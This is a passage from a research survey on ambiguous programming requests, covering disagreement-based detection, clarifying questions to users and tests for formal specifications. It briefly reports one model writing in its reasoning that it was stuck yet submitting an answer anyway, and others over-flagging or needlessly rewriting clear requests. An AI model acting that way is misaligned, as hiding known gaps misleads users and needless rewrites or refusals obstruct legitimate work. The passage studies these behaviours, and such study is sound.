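SpecFix, the tool by Jia and colleagues that rewrote about a quarter of the short exercises, relies on the worked examples in a description rather than on a user. It picks the largest group whose programs reproduce every example. If no group reproduces them all, it has the model repair a program from the largest group until that program does.

SpecFix then gives the model the chosen and rejected programs and prompts it for the smallest change to the text that allows the chosen program and rules out the rest. It keeps the change only if programs generated from the revised text agree more with one another and match the examples better.

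One exercise is to compute the surface area of a pyramid, but its text doesn't specify whether the given height is vertical or slanted. All of DeepSeek-V3's programs behaved the same way and failed the example. SpecFix repaired one of them and clarified in the text that the height is the slant height, after which every program was correct.

With these rewrites, GPT-4o's success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 82.0% to 87.6%, a relative gain of 6.8%. The gain was 0.9% when SpecFix rewrote only to reduce disagreement and 4.2% when it rewrote only to match the examples. Most of the benefit therefore came from the examples, which give some information about the intent that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of examples without help.

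### What disagreement proves

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give the method a mathematical basis. Suppose every input has exactly one correct output. Let E be the chance that a sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input, and I the chance that two sampled programs give different outputs. Whenever two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

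I ≤ 2E.

If programs disagree 20% of the time, they must be wrong at least 10% of the time. But the disagreement rate puts no upper limit on the error rate, because programs that all give the same wrong answer on every input never disagree and are always wrong.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models. The programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. When all ten programs agreed, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% overall.

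The inequality also requires each input to have only one correct output. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program must replace question marks with letters so that a target text appears in the result. For "??" and the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are right, so two correct programs can disagree.

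Even when disagreement proves an error, the request may be clear. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, compared clear requests with deliberately ambiguous versions of them. Ambiguity doubled how often two GPT-4 programs for the same HumanEval request gave different test results, from 14.1% of pairs to 28.3%. Because clear requests also produced disagreement, a tool that treats every difference as a sign of ambiguity would raise many false alarms. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) makes a similar point about question answering, where varied answers can also come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

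### When every program makes the same mistake

False alarms waste a user's time, but a missed ambiguity can leave the user with a wrong program and no warning. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied how often this happens. They call it "semantic collapse" when all the programs sampled for a request behave alike. The collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the user intended and detrimental if it isn't, but the programs alone can't show which it is.

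Task 294 in MBPP asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the tests require the largest integer. A developer could reasonably have meant either. The method does not flag the ambiguity because the model's programs all fall into one group.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on MBPP, HumanEval and 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems. They used the original descriptions and altered versions from earlier studies, sampled up to ten programs for each description, and compared the programs on each benchmark's test inputs. They counted a collapse as detrimental if none of the programs passed the tests.

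On the original descriptions, the rate was about 3% or more for HumanEval, 10% to 16% for MBPP and 18% to 32% for LiveCodeBench, depending on the model. These are GPT-4.1-mini's results:

| Benchmark and alteration | Detrimental collapse, original text | Detrimental collapse, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, made ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, requirement removed | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, made contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
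| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The largest increase for any model was 5.5-fold, to about 55% of MBPP tasks, probably with the contradictory descriptions, which also gave GPT-4.1-mini its highest rate. No program can fully satisfy a contradictory request, so the ambiguous and incomplete descriptions are a fairer test. They raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate on MBPP two- to threefold.

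Altering the text also made programs disagree more on average. The method therefore detects some of the added ambiguity, although the number of silent failures rises.

Questions based on differences between programs don't necessarily fix the main misreading either. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, and the answer will make the programs agree without making them correct. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, with a second model that knew the intent acting as the user. The success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions.

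### Hard problems or vague ones?

The high rate on LiveCodeBench is probably due more to hard problems than to vague ones. With the original text, GPT-4.1-mini failed all ten attempts on about 62% of the problems, and in roughly half of those failures all ten programs behaved alike. Without misinterpreting the request, a model can write several programs that share a wrong algorithm, such as the wrong formula in the road-network problem that Akli and colleagues describe.

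The unchanged rate on the altered text is weaker evidence for the same conclusion than it seems, because the alterations may not have made the problems vague. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Akli and colleagues' altered version omits "distinct positive", which would allow negative numbers and leave no smallest sum. But the description still gives 18 as the answer for n = 5 and k = 4, so a model can infer that the numbers must be positive.

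The choice of test inputs also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse on the altered LiveCodeBench problems fell by almost half when its programs were tested on inputs written by a model instead of the benchmark's own. So many of those programs had agreed only on the benchmark's inputs.

MBPP is a better guide to vagueness, since its exercises are easy and its descriptions short. GPT-4.1-mini had a detrimental collapse on about 42 MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis list 12 MBPP descriptions they found ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, but these are only examples, so it isn't clear how many of the collapses were due to the description.

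### How many samples are enough?

More samples make it less likely that a rare reading goes unseen. Richter and Papadakis use a bound adapted from Valentin and colleagues. Suppose that the next program has a chance greater than ε of behaving differently from the group. The chance that k programs in a row all agree is then at most about (1 − ε)^k. To bring this down to δ, a tool needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

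samples, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so k = 29. If a different behaviour had more than a 10% chance of appearing, 29 programs would all agree less than 5% of the time.

Ten samples, a common choice, rule out only a chance above 26% at the same 5% level. Lowering ε to 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples.

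The bound covers what the same model will do next time with the same prompt, settings and test inputs, not whether the shared reading is right. If a model always takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number, 300 samples will agree just as 29 did. In practice, going from 10 to 25 samples lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5% on MBPP and left it at 3.0% on HumanEval.

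### Using different models

A second model may read the request differently. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement between models as a strong sign that something needs checking, but agreement as only weak evidence of correctness, because the models share training data and default choices.

Disagreement between programs usually has causes other than an ambiguous request. Yang and colleagues compared programs from five models on clear tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python exercises, and found that 51.0% of pairs gave different test results. On ambiguous versions of the tasks, this rose only to 57.3%. The models differed greatly in ability, so their programs often disagreed even when the task was clear.

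*Doc2CI* (2026) reaches a similar result for configuration files that specify how a service builds and tests software. Of 86 large disagreements between models, only one came from a description that allowed several correct answers. It was harmless because the configuration language has two valid ways to write "Use Ubuntu 22.04". Comparing models may still expose some misreadings that one model alone would repeat, but someone has to sort through many irrelevant differences to find them.

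### Changing the task or the wording

A tool can change the task instead of the model. Dai and colleagues have a model solve both the original problem and a transformed one, such as finding the inputs that lead to a given output. The transformed problem usually requires a different algorithm, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in both solutions. In the problem with the question marks, GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time and made the same mistake 23% of the time. A majority vote would choose a program with that mistake, but comparing solutions to the original and transformed problems picked out the correct program.

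*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) applies the idea to formal specifications. The model writes each specification in two artificial languages, designed so that it can't reuse the structure of one version in the other. The tool accepts the result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. In one case study, a disagreement between the versions also revealed an ambiguity in the task.

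Both methods are better suited to catching reasoning errors than misreadings, though. If the model takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number, it can use that interpretation in both versions.

Paraphrasing has the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to interpret a question before it can rephrase it, so the new wording may allow only one reading. They instead make small mechanical edits, such as changing "Who" to "Which person", and check whether the answers change.

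Chen and colleagues tested this on question answering, not code, with models of up to 27 billion parameters. They measured how often a detector gives an ambiguous question a higher score than a clear one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Repeated sampling averaged 0.53 to 0.59, depending on the model and scoring method. The mechanical edits did better, averaging 0.62 to 0.64, but were still far from reliable.

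### Looking for ambiguity in the request itself

A model could also look for different readings of a task before it writes any code. For task 294, it might list the possible meanings of "maximum value" and write a program for each. Richter and Papadakis recommend sampling methods that aim for diverse readings, but they didn't test any.

When researchers have simply asked models whether requests are ambiguous, the models have flagged far too many. In the study by Yang and colleagues, only about half of the flagged requests were ambiguous. The test contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, so a model that flagged every request would have been right as often. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all of them. On one set of 164 ambiguous requests, it flagged about 98% but identified the unclear phrase or offered plausible readings for only a quarter.

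GPT-4o had a similar problem in SpecFix's tests. When asked directly, it rewrote 83% of the MBPP+ descriptions, and its success rate fell by about two points. Newer models may judge requests better, but these studies don't include any.

Another option is to train a model to recognise ambiguity and ask questions instead of guessing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) describes one such model, ClarifyCoder, whose developers trained it on synthetic examples. According to Richter and Papadakis, those examples came from ClarifyGPT's strategy. If so, the training data may lack ambiguities that never led programs to produce different outputs.

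Ambiguity may also be detectable inside a model before it answers. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found that a small number of neurons, sometimes just one, indicate whether a question is ambiguous. Changing the activity of these neurons could make a model decline to answer instead of answering directly. Such a signal could reveal an ambiguity that doesn't show in any of the model's answers. But the experiments used ordinary questions, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

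A checklist needs no access to the model at all. Yang and colleagues borrowed four kinds of ambiguity from requirements engineering, the study of how to establish and write down what software should do:

| Kind | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (a word) | Strings that contain a "pattern" | Exact text, or a search expression with wildcards |
| Syntactic (the grammar) | Sort the list and return the unique elements in "it" | The sorted list, or the original one |
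| Semantic (a phrase) | Remove "duplicate occurrences" | Keep one copy, or drop every repeated number |
| Vagueness (a missing detail) | Return the product of "the digits" | All digits, or only some of them |

A person or a model could check each request for these four kinds, whether or not sampled programs disagree. For task 294, the check should flag both the word "value" and the unspecified types in the list. Yang and colleagues used the four kinds to create ambiguous requests, but didn't test whether they help anyone find such requests.

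The last row also shows the kind of omission a checklist is likely to miss. The original task asked for the product of only the odd digits. Without the word "odd", the request looks complete, and a careful reader has little reason to ask which digits to multiply.

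## Does asking the user help, and what should be asked?

If a request leaves out the word "odd", an agent can't recover it by rereading the request, but the user could easily supply it. In experiments, agents usually succeed much more often when someone answers their questions. In most of these experiments, however, the answers come from a simulated user who already knows all of them.

### Choosing a test to show the user

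ClarifyGPT asks its questions in English, and the answers can be ambiguous too. A tool called TiCoder shows the user a concrete test instead. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced it, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it with programmers. It works in a loop:

1. A model writes candidate programs and candidate tests for the request.
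2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined, where "undefined" means that the function has no correct output for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then shows another test or stops.

If *a* programs pass a test and *b* programs fail it, the test's score is min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*). With ten programs, a five-five split scores 1, and either answer from the user removes five programs. A nine-one split scores 0.11, and the user's answer may remove only one.

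Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to find the shared elements of two lists. The user approves a test in which [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3], and rejects one in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. The rejection means that a shared element should appear only once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The user didn't have to state this rule, or even think of it before seeing the test.

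Some questions to the user are wasted. For one exercise, the highest-ranked test used an empty list, which the reference program can't handle. The right answer was therefore "undefined", which doesn't rule out any candidate programs.

With TiCoder and a simulated user who always answered correctly, GPT-4's success rate on MBPP rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer, but only to 83.7% after five. TiCoder chooses tests on which the candidate programs disagree, so, like the sampling methods, it can't detect a misreading that all the programs share. In that case every test scores zero, and the ranking doesn't favor the one that would expose the misreading.

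### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave each participant three short MBPP tasks, with a different assistant for each. Every task came with five AI-suggested programs, and the participant had to find the only correct one. One assistant just showed all five. Another first asked whether two tests should pass and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third hid the expected output of each test and asked the participant to supply it.

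| Assistant | Correct judgements | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45 | 328 s |
| User accepts or rejects a test | 84% | 28 | 284 s |
| User supplies the output | 64% | 30 | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, as are both reductions in mental load. The rise to 64% isn't, and neither are the differences in time.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The participants couldn't edit the prompts or the code, and they judged programs against someone else's request. The researchers also chose tests that would catch one or two of the faulty programs, which a model won't always do on its own. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of the 15 as academics.

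One task asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw a test with the list [1,2,4,6] and the answer 0 correctly accepted it. When the assistant hid the answer, half of the participants wrote 3. So some of those who accepted the 0 had probably not worked it out themselves, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that users might not catch a wrong answer if the tool proposed one. A single mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip a test.

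### Asking a client before building

A commissioned product can have dozens of points to settle, compared with only a few for a short function. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000.

The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can question a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then must build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements, and a second copy of the model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent passes a task only if its software passes every acceptance test. In a separate run, the agent uses the same conversation to answer questions about the requirements, which measures its understanding apart from its code.

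GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models and passed 67% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%. Two of the weaker models also attempted the tasks without any client, and again with the complete requirements from the start:

| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information accounts for the 69-point gap between 6% and 75% for Luna, and asking recovered 43 of those points. The remaining 25 points mostly reflect implementation errors, since Luna failed those tasks even with everything written down. For this model on these tasks, incomplete specifications therefore caused far more failures than coding did.

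The scoring makes the gap look larger, because one missed detail fails a whole task. Luna met 37.5% of individual requirements without asking questions, 82.7% after asking and 93.2% when given complete requirements. Some of the missing information also matters more for passing the tests than it would to a client. The acceptance tests have to run on every agent's software, so they need fixed ways of starting the program and fixed input and output formats, which the agent has to find out. Agents on SWE-bench Verified failed for a similar reason when the tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned.

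Even with the agents asking questions, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request by the end of a typical conversation, depending on the model. The agents still gave wrong answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, and incomplete answers for another 2.4% to 14.9%.

An agent can also state a requirement correctly and then fail to implement it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error and that an empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so it raised no error.

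Li and colleagues also let the two weaker models keep asking questions while they coded. Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, possibly because new answers arrived after the agent had built on old assumptions, and it lost track of which ones still held. Stronger models might cope better, but the researchers didn't test them this way.

Real clients would probably be less helpful than the simulated one. The simulated client had the full requirements, yet roughly 300 of the 561 first drafts that the checker sent back were wrong. The checker caught most of these errors before they reached the agent, but a freelancer's client has no such checker.

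### Which details are worth asking about

An agent that can ask only a few questions should ask about things that affect the result and that the user is likely to know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions in *Asking What Matters*, using bug reports from SWE-bench Verified.

An agent attempted 700 versions of the reports with different kinds of information removed, and its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The study compared the kinds using Shapley values, which average how much one kind of information changes the predicted chance of success across different combinations of the others. Details of the error itself, such as a stack trace or an example of the wrong output, accounted for about a third of the total weight. Details of how to implement the fix accounted for 18%, and the expected behaviour for only about 10%.

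This order is only a rough guide because the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it applies to bug reports, where an error message can lead an agent straight to the faulty line. Somebody commissioning new software has no error message to give, so the expected behaviour is likely to matter far more. The paper also argues that the most common gap isn't the most harmful, but its table and text give opposite figures for how often error details and expected behaviour are missing.

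To study which questions users can answer, the researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full bug report but not in the shortened one. Some of their examples:

| Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Can you share the stack trace? | In what order does the middleware run? |
| Which Python version do you use? | What is the optimal version? |
| Can you give a ten-line script that shows the bug? | Can you describe your entire architecture? |

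Users can answer a question if they only have to look at, copy or run something, but not if they have to diagnose the problem, which is what they wanted the agent to do.

The researchers then trained a small model, Clariti, to ask relevant and answerable questions, and tested it on 250 reports with GPT-5 simulating the user. The coding agent solved 22.4% of the issues with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. It solved 36.8% with Clariti's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three issues. But Clariti asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

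One report concerned unwanted spaces in a PDF. Clariti asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or were "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting software that few users would know. Still, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

### The price of a question

Each question takes up the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c. Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and ε the chance that the user's answer is wrong. Guessing then has an expected cost of eL, while asking costs c + εL. Asking is cheaper when

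e > c/L + ε,

a rule that *CAPTURE* (2026) derives for AI agents that have to infer a user's preferences.

Take the request to remove duplicates, and say that a wrong program costs the user an hour, a question takes three minutes, and the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. If the agent is 70% sure that the user wants to keep one copy of each number, guessing costs 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average and asking costs 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 6. The result changes with the assumptions:

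| Assumptions | Expected cost of guessing | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a wrong guess | 18 min | 6 min |
| 8% chance of a wrong guess | 4.8 min | 6 min |
| 8% chance, but a mistake costs ten hours | 48 min | 33 min |
| 30% chance, but the user is wrong half the time | 18 min | 33 min |

An agent that is fairly sure what the user wants should usually write a small program without asking, but with the same confidence it should ask before deleting a database. The last row describes a user who may answer unreliably, like the participants who had to supply the output for [1,2,4,6], and an unreliable answer can be worse than none.

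Decision theorists call the benefit of asking a question the "value of information", an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents in tasks such as booking flights. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method got better results with fewer questions than several other methods in question answering and household planning. Neither of these last two papers tested the idea on software.

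The difficulty is estimating e. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted "maximum value" the same way every time, so an agent that judged its uncertainty by comparing the programs it generated would estimate e as close to zero and never ask the user.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Models from 2024 and 2025 asked far too few clarifying questions. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, two PhD students deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. Each problem needed about 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning turned on.

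Encouragement in the prompt helps some models. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave agents either a full GitHub issue or a vague summary of one. These are the results for three of the six models:

| Model and prompt | Failed to ask about a vague summary | Asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
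| Qwen 3 Coder, either prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told it may ask | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |

When the agents had to ask questions, their success on the vague summaries rose by up to 74% in relative terms. When only encouraged to ask, Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. This way, Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information with four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

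Some gaps become visible only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five obstacles that the agent can't resolve by itself. One task requires the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the obstacles.

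The benchmark penalises agents for asking too few questions or too many irrelevant ones. Its main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and the share of obstacles it asked about. If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, it scores 14.5% even if those four cover four of the five obstacles.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask for missing information. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing, while Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had no access to it.

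This is compatible with SWE-Clar's finding that questions worked better before coding than during it, because those agents could also inspect the project files before asking. Both results suggest that an agent should explore first, then ask, then build.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and GPT-5.4 at 9.7% across both kinds of task. A change in the test setup may explain part of the rise, since Opus 4.6's score rose from about 24% in April to 38.3%. However, the best models now score far above 38.3%.

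Training probably contributed. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But methods that work for gaps that block a task may not work for unstated rules. The agents in AM-Bench seldom asked about missing constraints, because they could finish the work without knowing them.

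### Answers the user doesn't have

These benchmarks all assume that somebody knows the answer. HiL-Bench requires every obstacle to have exactly one correct resolution. In SWE-Clar, the requirements come from what real clients said or implied to their freelancers, so a need that nobody noticed during the job is missing from both the simulated client's replies and the acceptance tests. The scores therefore measure how well agents recover existing information, not how often a user has nothing useful to say.

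A good test can sometimes help with this, since the user who rejects [2,2] may never have thought about repeated elements before seeing it. But the model has to generate that test. If the user doesn't think of attackers and the model's tests don't cover them, there may be no check on whether a web form keeps other people's data private.

Users may also approve a test without thinking, as they often do with an agent's permission requests. Asking them to write the expected output themselves makes this harder, but they then make mistakes of their own. A tool could reduce the effect of these mistakes by asking again when an answer is surprising. If a user writes 3 for the list [1,2,4,6] and most of the candidate programs return 0, showing the user both answers would be safer than discarding those programs.

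## How can a formal specification be tested before anyone relies on it?

A user who can't read Dafny or Lean can still judge whether a single output is right, and TiCoder relies on this. Developers can similarly test a complete formal specification on particular cases before they trust a proof. They can also search it for contradictions, compare it with another version, or check it against records of a running system.

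### Right outputs and altered ones

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, checks a specification against a function's existing tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output. The specification should accept every pair. A tool then alters each output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping an element from a list or inserting a random one, and the specification should reject the altered pairs.

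A computer often can't run a condition that begins with "for all", so Lahiri's tool uses the verifier. It replaces the body of the Dafny function with the input and output of one test, and the verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for that pair. This works even before anyone has written the program.

One of the examples is a function that returns the shared elements of two arrays. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition with two parts:

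- if a number is in the result, it is in both arrays;
- no number occurs twice in the result.

For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5]. The specification accepts it and rejects [6], which isn't in the second array. But it also accepts either [4] or [5] alone. Even an empty list passes, as Lahiri points out in the later article on intent formalization, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass verification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first part fixes this by requiring the result to contain every shared number.

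Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but it rejected only 60% of the altered outputs. They had given the same label to a specification for finding the largest difference between two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a million would pass for a list of small numbers. The method also exposed mistakes in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

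The score depends on how the tool alters the outputs. Here the tool exposed the fault by dropping a number. If it had only inserted numbers into [4,5], the faulty specification would have scored a perfect 1, because any extra number is either a repeat or not shared.

The tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Many of the failures came from parsing problems, but some proofs are hard to automate. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to rule out every smaller divisor. The tool also counts a failed proof as a rejection, although a verifier can fail because a proof is difficult. Lahiri expects this to be rare, because the tool first proves that the specification accepts the correct output, and the two proofs differ in only one value.

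Random testing can supply many more cases than a few stored tests. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey used property-based testing on AI-written specifications of Lean programs in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions. They found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were underspecified.

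### Tests that should fail

Testing a postcondition against correct outputs shows that it is too restrictive only if it wrongly rejects one of them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of test for this. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote contracts for 110 Dafny programs that already had code, an English description and tests. Dafny checks such tests using only the function's contract, not its body, so a test passes only if the contract guarantees the stated result.

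The model's contracts for 106 programs were equivalent to those of experts. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too permissive and one had a postcondition that was too restrictive. That postcondition required a search function to return the first position where a value occurs, although the description asks for any such position.

In the array [3,2,1,3], the value 3 is at positions 0 and 3. The ordinary test requires the answer to be 0 or 3, and the overly strict contract passes it, so the researchers also wrote a test that requires the answer to be 0. The verifier can't prove this from a faithful contract, which also allows 3, so a successful proof shows that the contract is too strict.

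When Claude received the results of such tests, it corrected all four contracts. But the researchers already knew from the comparison with the experts' versions which four were wrong, so the study doesn't show how many faults these tests would find without that help. Somebody also has to think of each false claim before testing it.

### Breaking the program or tightening the specification

Programmers have long used mutation testing to judge their tests. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and good tests should then fail. *MutDafny* (2025) applies this method to specifications. If a program still verifies after the tool puts a fault into it, the specification may be too weak. *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with formal models of systems,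 in which the specifications in two case studies caught only 40% and 60% of the altered models.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, alter the specification instead. Their tool starts with a program that already has a complete proof and works as follows:

1. It makes one small change to the specification, such as turning "less than or equal to" into "less than".
2. It discards the new version if it is equivalent to the original, weaker than it, or trivially true.
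3. It runs the whole proof again with the new version.
4. If the proof succeeds, the original specification allows something that the program never does, and a person decides whether it should.

In the verified file server daisy-nfsd, this revealed a gap in the specifications of two operations. A server that always responded to those operations with an error would have passed verification. Of the 61 altered specifications that survived across all the systems tested, the researchers judged 13 to be false alarms. The method can be slow, taking up to 191 minutes for one specification in a large system on a cluster of 21 servers. It can also miss an error that the program and the specification share, because the program then does what the faulty specification requires.

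The researchers found more faults with simpler methods than with mutation testing. They found ten specification faults in six real verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them. Mutation testing led to only two, while five came from a short script that flags inputs and outputs the postconditions don't mention. In Amazon's verified encryption library, for example, the contract was so loose that an encryption function could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass verification.

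The remaining three faults were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The researchers wrote small proofs about particular actions an attacker should or shouldn't be able to take. The specification didn't let an attacker reuse signatures from some of the messages it had received. When the researchers removed this restriction, the proof of safety failed, and they constructed an attack that broke the protocol's main guarantee. Another fault let the attacker use honest participants' signatures that it had never received, and the original proof had succeeded only because the faults cancelled each other out.

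### What a score of 0.36 leaves out

Mutation testing often gives a specification a single score, which can be hard to act on. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, illustrate this with a Java method, changeCase, that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract for it:

- the input must lie between "A" and "z" in the standard character order;
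- if the input is a lowercase letter, the output must be a capital.

The method passes verification, but both conditions are wrong. The precondition is too restrictive because it excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too permissive because it accepts "C" as the output for "b" and any output for "B".

An earlier benchmark, FormalBench, scores a contract by the share of faulty versions of the method that fail verification. For changeCase there are 33 such versions:

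| Contract | Versions that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 0.09 |
| As the model wrote it | 12 | 0.36 |
| With the precondition removed | 13 | 0.39 |
| With an exact postcondition for every case | 31 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.36 is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which condition to change or whether to loosen or tighten it. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but raises the score only slightly, and the gain is accidental because the additional failure comes from a range check that the verifier can't prove. No contract can score 1, because two of the altered versions behave exactly like the original.

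Misu and colleagues instead calculate four scores, one for each way in which a condition can be wrong:

| Cases | What the contract should do | Fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Accept them | Postcondition too restrictive |
| Altered outputs | Reject them | Postcondition too permissive |
| Valid inputs | Accept them | Precondition too restrictive |
| Inputs that make the method fail | Reject them | Precondition too permissive |

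For each case, the verifier tries to prove both that the contract accepts it and that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. This avoids treating a failed proof as a rejection, which Lahiri's tool does.

The researchers applied these tests to 14,936 Java specifications, most of them written by language models, that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones.

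Coding agents wrote better specifications when they could see the four scores. Codex produced a verified specification that met both thresholds for 75% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on another, up from 25%. Claude Code improved less, from 23% to 28% on the second benchmark, and the share of its specifications that verified at all fell from 68% to 45%. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

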